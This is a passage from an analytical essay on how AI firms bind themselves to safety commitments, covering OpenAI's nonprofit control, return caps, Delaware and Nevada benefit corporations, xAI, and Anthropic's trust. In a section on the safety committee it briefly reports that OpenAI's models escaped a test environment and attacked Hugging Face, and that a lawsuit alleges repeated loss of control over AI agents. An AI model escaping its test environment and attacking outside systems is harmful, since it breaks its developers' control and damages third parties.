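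Martin reports a related argument by George Downs and David Rocke that a somewhat weaker agreement between states can last longer. If the benefits of an agreement suddenly fall while the punishment for breaking it stays high, states may leave it altogether.

These are good reasons to let firms revise their promises, but not to let them do it whenever they like. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company, whose drafters expected to have made mistakes. Its terms can change a great deal, but neither company can change them alone. A difference of more than 10% between the contract price and the market price counts as a hardship. The company that claims hardship must support the claim with data, and the two then have 60 days to agree on a remedy. If they can't, the matter goes to arbitration.

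A similar rule for safety commitments could require the firm to state in advance what kind of evidence would justify a change, publish its case when it wants one, and leave the decision to someone who doesn't profit from it. A firm that can revise its promise at will needs only to publish a new document, and it loses little more than reputation by backing out.

A revision rule weakens the promise somewhat if the arbitrator makes mistakes. The firm with a cost of backing out of 6 and a temptation of 4 won't break its promise outright. Suppose asking for a change costs it 1. If the arbitrator wrongly approves 10% of unjustified requests, asking gains the firm 0.4 on average, so it doesn't ask. If the arbitrator wrongly approves 30%, asking gains it 1.2, so it asks and sometimes succeeds. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on who the arbitrator is and who appoints them.

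Waiting periods are a simpler safeguard. In another version of Schelling's example, the buyer is an agent whose directors have authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. He can refuse to go higher because nobody can change his instructions in time. An AI firm that has to wait six months before a new rule takes effect can still correct a mistaken rule, but it can't rewrite one the week a rival releases a better model. When firms have good reasons to act quickly, these will mostly be reasons to add safeguards, so the waiting period only needs to apply to changes that loosen a rule.

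## Control by a nonprofit

One way to leave a decision to people who don't profit from it is to give it to a nonprofit. A nonprofit can earn any amount, but it has no owners, and the people who run it may not share out what it earns. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), and argued that it makes nonprofits useful where buyers can't judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays a relief charity to feed people abroad doesn't see whether the food arrives. A business could send less food and keep the difference, but a nonprofit's managers have less reason to do this because they can't keep the money.

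### Why giving up the profits can be a signal

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model on this idea in *Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). A founder sells a service whose quality buyers can't write into a contract. Cutting quality saves money, but it also bothers the founder to some degree. In an ordinary business the founder keeps every dollar saved. In a nonprofit the founder can only spend it on perquisites, such as a nicer office or a lighter workload, and a dollar spent that way is worth only d, which is less than 1. The founder chooses nonprofit status if

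d × (nonprofit surplus) − discomfort in a nonprofit > profit − discomfort in an ordinary business.

Suppose good care in a nursing home costs 80 and poor care costs 60. Families expect an ordinary business to skimp, so they pay it 100, but they would pay a nonprofit 130. A nonprofit's founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, which are worth half of what they cost. To a founder who cares about the patients, skimping feels like a loss of 18. In an ordinary business, this founder would skimp anyway, because it saves 20, and end up with 40 − 18 = 22. In a nonprofit, the saving is worth only 10 to the founder, who would provide good care and end up with half of the surplus of 50, which is 25. The founder therefore prefers the nonprofit.

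A founder who cares only about money could also set up a nonprofit, collect the 130 and provide poor care. But the surplus of 70 would be worth only 35 in perquisites, less than the 40 an ordinary business would bring in. So only the caring founder would choose nonprofit status, which also makes that founder behave better. Glaeser and Shleifer were mostly interested in this second effect.

The separation is fragile. If insiders find better ways to take money out, for instance by having the nonprofit buy from companies they own, d rises, and imitation becomes profitable once d exceeds about 0.57. The money-minded founder may also hope to turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company later and take the surplus of 70 in cash. If the chance of conversion is better than one in seven, the nonprofit is the more profitable choice. Founding a nonprofit is therefore good evidence about a founder only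 if outsiders can be fairly sure the founder can't convert it later.

### OpenAI from charity to parent company

OpenAI filed a certificate in Delaware on December 8, 2015, as a corporation without stock, and later used it to register with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017). Its stated purpose, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity rather than advancing "the private gain of any person". The founders gave up the chance to own a company that investors would later value at hundreds of billions of dollars. But few people in 2015 expected such a valuation, so the choice is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks today.

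By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk, who gave about $38 million over several years, wanted control of it and left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board still ran everything, but the nondistribution constraint now covered only the parent, so investors and employees could own a share of the profits.

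It has also weakened at the top. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. Yet *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical audit of the company, estimates that his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold stakes. These deals may be good for OpenAI, but arrangements of this kind raise d, and outsiders can't easily tell a fair price from a generous one.

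### What the 2023 dismissal showed

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of its six members made the decision. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Reuters reported that some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the board. A sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was also in doubt, and many signers stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. By Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had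 removed him left the board.

The directors controlled OpenAI and were not outvoted, but most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and another employer with computing power and a license to OpenAI's technology was ready to hire them. Voting control gives a board much less power when the company depends on people who can leave.

Still, this was not a clear test of safety against profit. The directors gave the public almost no explanation, and a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a dangerous test result might keep far more of its staff, because it could give them a reason for its decision.

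The episode changed what investors believed about the nonprofit's control, which they could previously treat as a formality. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, they reportedly balked at the arrangement afterward, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning to end it.

### The plan to end control and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

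Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, after news of the plan leaked, and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also said in its own announcement that it had decided after talking to their offices and hearing from civic leaders.

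The May plan left a large gap. Not For Private Gain pointed out that managers of the old company had a primary duty to advance the mission, but directors of the new one would not. Without that duty, the nonprofit could appoint directors and still might be unable to make them put the mission first. Negotiations continued for five more months, partly over this problem.

OpenAI's recapitalization, which replaced its old ownership arrangements with ordinary stock, closed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft could also have blocked it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Microsoft agreed in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion, slightly more than the nonprofit received. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

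| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's power | Management of the whole business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | None | None |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus everything above the return cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

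The warrant is a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

### The conditions, clause by clause

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a 28-clause memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025. Delaware stated the next day that it did not object, subject to nearly the same conditions.

Clause 2 gives the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets, create other shares that vote on directors, or alter its charter in ways that specially harm the Foundation's rights. These powers last only while the Foundation holds its special Class N stock, and clause 2 leaves the decision to give up that stock to the Foundation's board.

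Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation isn't alone in being able to remove directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also do so, though other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26% of the shares against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor it. If the Foundation sold those shares, which it may do without losing its Class N shares, two thirds of the votes would be enough. The Foundation could still choose the replacement, but a director who expects shareholders to remove anyone too cautious might be less cautious.

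Clause 8 requires the company's board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. This goes much further than a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing duty. But the mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and the clause doesn't stop a director from approving the quick release of a risky model in the mistaken belief that it would do so.

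Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its papers. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, in line with earlier practice. A September 2024 board resolution defines that practice, but OpenAI hasn't published it, so outsiders don't know how far the right extends.

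Clause 13 obliges the company to lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The power to enforce the conditions lies with the attorneys general. The California agreement has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but no one else can sue on the basis of being a beneficiary.

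Clause 19 gives California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its Class N rights. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, ask a judge to stop the change, but the clause does not provide a veto. Without notice, the attorney general might learn of a change only once it was very hard to undo.

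### The deadline for a second independent director

When the agreement took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware required at least two such directors, counting Kolter, by October 28, 2026, a year after the recapitalization.

Critics were still waiting in early September 2026. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and is a senior adviser at the US government's center for AI standards. He can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot vote at them.

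California's wording is slightly different, with clause 14 saying that at least one "current" director, in addition to the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" more naturally means anyone on the board when the deadline arrives, and even *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met. If it instead means someone who was a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and an existing director should have left the company's board.

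It also calls the appointment the bare minimum. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the company's. OpenAI could have complied by moving any director off the company's board. Instead it appointed a researcher known for taking catastrophic risk seriously, which went slightly beyond the conditions. But OpenAI was then facing public anger and a state investigation over a serious security incident, and a firm that cared only about profit would also have wanted a respected safety researcher at that point.

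The Foundation's rights do not expire if OpenAI lists on the stock market, and no clause exempts a listing from them. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive an offering, which could come in 2027 or sooner. Preparations for the offering have already changed the boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. They joined both boards, and Not For Private Gain notes that their companies are significant OpenAI customers.

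### What the Musk verdict decided

In August 2024 Musk tried to enforce the original promise himself by suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he at least didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI argued that the three years had started long before then, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted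 it and dismissed the claims.

The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or whether Musk's gifts had created one, which OpenAI's lawyers denied because he gave the money without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach the defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the finding substantive, but it concerned Musk's timing and doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise. Musk has said he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

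A time limit on lawsuits works badly for promises that weaken in steps. A donor who sues over an early step will struggle to show much harm, but if the donor waits until the harm is obvious, the limit may have been running for years. Schelling's advice to attach a penalty to each small step applies here, but a private donor has no practical way to follow it. The attorneys general were in a better position because they stepped in before the 2025 change took effect.

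The suit did reveal some facts that the public had no other way to learn. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback.

### Companies that foundations have controlled for decades

OpenAI's structure is unusual in the United States, partly because in 1969 Congress barred most private foundations from holding more than about 20% of a company's voting stock. Similar structures are common in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the diabetes drug Ozempic and has been publicly listed for decades, with about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes. The foundation's extra votes come from a class of shares that does not trade, and its statutes forbid it to sell those shares. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast,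 can give up its controlling stock by a vote of its board.

Such control can last more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. In 2007, because the company needed money for an acquisition, the foundation changed its rules so that it could own less than half of the shares, but it kept a majority of the votes. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundations are much more stable owners than other owners are. A widely quoted figure from the same research group is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies.

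These figures probably overstate the benefits of foundation ownership. Founders tend to leave companies to foundations after the companies have succeeded, so the comparison partly reflects how strong the companies already were. A company can also survive without keeping to its mission. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how fast to renew the board, and the foundation's chairman took over as company chairman. The foundation was worried that the company was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, so it used its control to push for better commercial results. The Danish record is good evidence that foundations can keep control of a company after it lists on the stock market. It is much weaker evidence that they will give up profit for a mission, because companies that make insulin and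 beer rarely have to choose between the two.

Hershey is the American case most like OpenAI's. A trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children controls the chocolate company, and in 2002 the trustees tried to sell the business. Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale. The trustees gave up. Outside enforcement worked, but at least as much because of local politics as because of the trust's purpose.

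### How much control is left

Observers disagree about whether OpenAI's nonprofit still controls anything important. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the attorney Tyler Whitmer, who campaigned against the original plan, argues that the outcome goes a fair way toward protecting the mission, because the charitable purpose now legally governs safety decisions and a committee can block releases. The two formal delays support this, since a committee that existed only for show would not have asked for any. But outsiders don't know how long the delays were or what they cost, and a three-day pause on a minor product would count the same as a three-month pause on the company's best model.

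Others think the control is nominal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* stresses that the two boards are almost identical and that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. This is the more serious criticism. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation considers replacing the company's directors, those nine are deciding whether to replace themselves. Clause 21 requires them to attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the training doesn't remove this conflict of interest. The Foundation can also change the arrangement by giving up Class N, so that decision rests largely with the same nine people, subject to the attorneys general.

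The committee may not be able to use the power it has. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and the committee's members are part-time directors. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after weeks of warning signs inside the company. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but it hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. The committee's right to halt a release is of little use against a danger that arises during testing if its members don't hear about the tests.

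The Foundation also bears part of the cost of caution. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have reduced the Foundation's original stake by $1.3 billion, money it could otherwise have spent on curing diseases. The warrant strengthens the incentive to avoid delay, because it pays out only if the share price grows very fast. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit was to receive all profits above the cap, but those profits were remote. The directors don't personally receive the Foundation's money, so their incentive is weaker than that of ordinary owners, but they are not the disinterested judges that the theory of nonprofits assumes.

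The attorneys general are the remaining explanation for why the nonprofit kept control. Its own board proposed the 2024 plan that would have ended that control, so the board does not explain why it survived. Without the officials' power to object, OpenAI would probably be an ordinary public benefit corporation today, with a wealthy charity that did not control it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) makes a similar claim, that his office secured concessions to protect charitable assets and put safety first. The evidence fits that claim better than it fits either of the other two views. The structure has held because officials outside the firm could go to court, so its survival shows much more about the law than about OpenAI's willingness to give up profit.

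The commitment is also only about as strong as the two offices that enforce it. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care less about enforcement or more about keeping a large employer in the state. The conditions Bonta announced include OpenAI's promise to stay in California, so his office has something to lose if it pushes too hard.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and not on the 2025 agreement, so a court could rule on OpenAI's safety practices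 without deciding whether the Foundation's directors fulfilled their duty to the mission.

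## Capped returns and public benefit charters

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim on the company's profits as well as control over it. The claim came from return caps, contract terms that limit an investor's total return, usually to a multiple of the sum invested. When OpenAI (2019) created its for-profit arm, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the nonprofit anything above the caps. Employees' stakes were also capped. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected lower ones in later rounds.

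### The arithmetic of a cap

Under the first-round terms, an investor who puts in an amount I receives the smaller of 100 × I and V, the amount the stake would pay without a cap. The nonprofit receives the rest of V.

When OpenAI announced the terms, TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only at $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a stake worth less than that. If the stake were worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

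A cap this high costs an investor little at the start. Suppose the $10 million stake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching $3 billion, and otherwise stays below the cap. The cap then costs the investor $200,000 on average, or 2% of the investment. If the company does well and the chance rises to one in five, the same cap costs $400 million on average. Investors therefore have the most reason to push for removing a cap when the nonprofit is most likely to gain from it.

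A lower cap is a stronger signal because investors give up more of their potential returns from the beginning. Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019.

### Whether a cap makes investors more careful

Weiss finds two purposes in OpenAI's descriptions of the cap. The cap would share the wealth from a huge success, and it would make investors and employees less eager to pursue profit at the expense of safety. The sharing follows directly from the contract, but the effect on behavior is doubtful.

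In an example from Weiss, an investor owns half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor with a $50 million cap gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, and so has a financial reason to oppose it. A $500 million cap would not change either outcome.

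The example depends on the safety feature being a gamble. Releasing a dangerous model early is often a bigger gamble, since it might double the company's value or ruin it, and an investor whose stake is already worth nearly as much as the cap allows would have reason to oppose that too. So a cap could encourage caution, but only once the investor's stake is worth nearly that much.

Investors can also profit in ways a cap doesn't cover. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI, and Fortune reported that under the 2025 deal OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A cap on returns does little to restrain an investor of this kind.

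### How OpenAI loosened and removed the cap

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed. According to 2023 press reports collected in the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 times in four years and 600 times in ten. An investor below the cap in 2025 would reach it only if their stake grew faster than 20% a year.

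Investors then asked OpenAI to remove the cap. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, and ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that the company had promised those investors it would remove the cap within two years. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors in its last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

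Altman gave a different reason in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said more capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

His argument is partly convincing, because competition makes enormous profits less likely for any one company. But a high cap would then rarely take effect, and investors would lose little by keeping it. Perhaps investors thought OpenAI might still make enormous profits, or their own caps were much lower than 100 times. They may also have disliked a nonstandard stake that would be hard to resell. OpenAI's remark about conventional equity fits this last explanation. OpenAI has not published the caps, which would help outsiders judge the other two.

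The cap had become a constraint by the time OpenAI removed it. The value of the Foundation's new stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If we ignore the shares OpenAI issued to later investors, anyone who bought in when the company was worth less than $5 billion had made 100 times their money.

Everyone now holds ordinary stock, which has no cap on its value. The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the old caps in exchange for its 26% stake and a warrant for more shares. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table uses an illustrative total of $1 trillion for all the caps and leaves out the warrant and the small stake the nonprofit held before.

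| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row, but OpenAI hasn't published enough of its terms to show by how much. The new arrangement is better for the Foundation in most ordinary futures and gives it money to spend now. But it is probably much worse for the Foundation in the future the cap was meant for, in which one company captures a large part of the world's wealth.

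The exchange resembles Schelling's house example, in which the seller can pay a third person to cancel the buyer's bet. The nonprofit was entitled to the money above the cap, so investors needed its agreement, and a large stake gave it a reason to agree. The attorneys general could have objected, but they seem to have treated the cap as an asset with a price. Delaware News (2025) lists the Delaware attorney general's three aims in the review as the primacy of the safety mission, nonprofit control and fair treatment of the nonprofit, including financially. A fair payment could satisfy the third aim without a cap, which may be why the negotiations preserved nonprofit control but removed the cap.

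OpenAI also removed the cap without drawing attention to it. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board chair's announcement of the new structure, did not mention the cap. Weiss, a legal scholar who studied the arrangement closely, wrote only that OpenAI's wording "could be read as suggesting" a rollback.

### What a public benefit charter requires

OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each.

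A director meets this duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If a board read a report that a new model might help criminals and then looked at the sales forecast, a court would probably accept a decision either to release the model or to shelve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so a director whose shares would gain from the release can still count as disinterested.

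Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the public benefit, because directors owe them no duty on account of it. Stockholders can sue if they hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. The lower threshold matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both plan to list. Stockholders in a private company worth $1 trillion would need shares worth $20 billion to sue, but if the company were listed, thousands of investors would each hold enough to sue alone.

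Listing therefore makes the duty easier to enforce, though not necessarily in the public's favor, because a stockholder who thinks the directors have given too little weight to profit can use the same provision. Weiss reports no known suits under that provision in Delaware.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require two thirds of the voting stock to approve leaving the form or changing the stated benefit. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), the state lowered this to a simple majority in 2020, unless a company's charter sets a higher bar. Some companies had avoided the form for fear that investors would worry about being unable to sell easily. The change made the form more attractive but also easier to abandon. Outsiders can learn more from whether a company's charter requires a supermajority than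 from its PBC status.

### How xAI left the form

xAI chose Nevada, whose law is stricter on paper. The comparison below draws on the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to leave | Majority, unless the charter requires more | Two thirds of every class of shares, including nonvoting classes |
| Reporting | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year, using an outside standard |
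| Who can sue for the company | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million if listed | Holders of 2% of a class, any director, and a few others |

Musk's company registered as X.AI Corp. on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's stated purpose as having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada uses the same words to define the general benefit that every benefit corporation must pursue, so xAI had promised nothing specific to AI.

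In May 2024, 14 months after registering, xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports this, citing a CNBC report on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission. The required two-thirds shareholder vote was evidently no obstacle. It protects a commitment only if a third of some class of shareholders might object, and people who had recently invested in a company run by Musk were unlikely to.

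Hardly anyone seems to have noticed that xAI dropped its PBC status. A year later, Altman's letter to employees still named xAI as an example of an AGI company with the PBC form, although he was defending himself against Musk in court and had good reason to point out the change. The filing was public, but it could hurt xAI's reputation only if people read it. The duty was also light, so dropping it spared xAI little beyond a yearly report and a small risk of lawsuits. xAI may have wanted a more conventional structure for investors, but if so, it was unwilling to keep even such a light commitment for the public benefit.

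### Changes in the stated purpose

A company can also keep its legal form but change its stated purpose. When OpenAI began in 2015, it aimed to develop digital intelligence in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". By 2019 its mission was for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which it planned to achieve mainly by trying to "build safe AGI and share the benefits". According to Weiss, OpenAI still described its mission as safe and broadly beneficial AGI in August 2024. The mission on OpenAI's current structure page mentions benefiting all of humanity but no longer mentions safety or sharing.

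The shorter wording is less of a retreat than it seems, because it keeps the goal of benefiting humanity and drops only the means. OpenAI has also accepted a firmer duty elsewhere, since its agreement with California requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The change still weakens the commitment, because the mission no longer defines what a safe decision is. A director who believes that rapid release benefits humanity most can now cite the mission without having to account for the word "safe".

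Anthropic's stated purpose moved in the other direction, if at all. Willison (2026) compared certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates, up to 2024, replaced this with the "long term benefit of humanity". The new phrase is a somewhat better fit for a company worried about distant catastrophes, but both versions are so broad that almost any business plan would satisfy them.

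### Legal cover to refuse profit

Defenders of the PBC form argue that it protects directors who want to be cautious. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the public's interests, but generally only as a way to increase shareholders' wealth in the long run. Weiss thinks ordinary corporate law already protects cautious directors well enough. Directors can plausibly argue that unsafe AI is bad for business, courts rarely second-guess them, and venture investors rarely sue.

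Weiss's argument is strongest for private startups, because a listed company's shareholders include funds that don't mind offending founders. The PBC form also helps in two situations where the usual defense fails. When an ordinary company is about to be sold for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price, whereas a PBC's directors can also consider what the buyer would do with the technology. Directors of an ordinary company also take a legal risk if they openly admit to sacrificing shareholders' money for the public. PBC directors can announce that they gave up a billion dollars for safety, which makes a costly signal easier to send.

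Investors may also take the duty seriously. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that some could discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a PBC. If they do, the commitment costs the founders money through a lower share price.

But legal protection only helps directors who already want to refuse the profit. The lenient test protects reckless boards as much as cautious ones, and neither company has to show that it ever chose the public over its stockholders. The exception is OpenAI's safety and security decisions, where its agreement with California puts the mission first.

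How directors use their freedom therefore depends mostly on who can appoint and remove them. Directors of a Delaware company must also propose any charter change before stockholders can vote on it. At Anthropic, where the founders control the general vote, the trustees' power to choose most of the board probably does more to protect the stated purpose than the PBC form.

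## Independent trustees with power over the board

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees choose most of the company's directors. They have no profit interest and can override investors to protect the company's stated mission. Unlike most directors of OpenAI's Foundation, they don't sit on the board they oversee.

### How the trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which instead pursues the company's own stated purpose. It has no beneficiaries who could sue, so the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The public can't sue the trustees for being too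 lenient with the company, and those who can sue are more likely to think them too strict.

The trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic increased that number as time passed and it raised more money, and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any case. Investors therefore had time to see how the trustees behaved before control passed to them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus for the company's share sale that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

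One of those four seats requires an additional approval. The trust has a majority of only one seat, so anyone who can withhold that approval can leave the trust with three of six directors.

The trustees can't stop a model's release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the company's filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can advise, and Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a change in who owns most of the shares.

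Trustees who objected to such a step would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with people who would vote against it, before the company went ahead. That could work for a merger, which takes months, but it is much less useful against a model release, which can happen faster than trustees can recruit a new director.

### Who the trustees are and whom they have chosen

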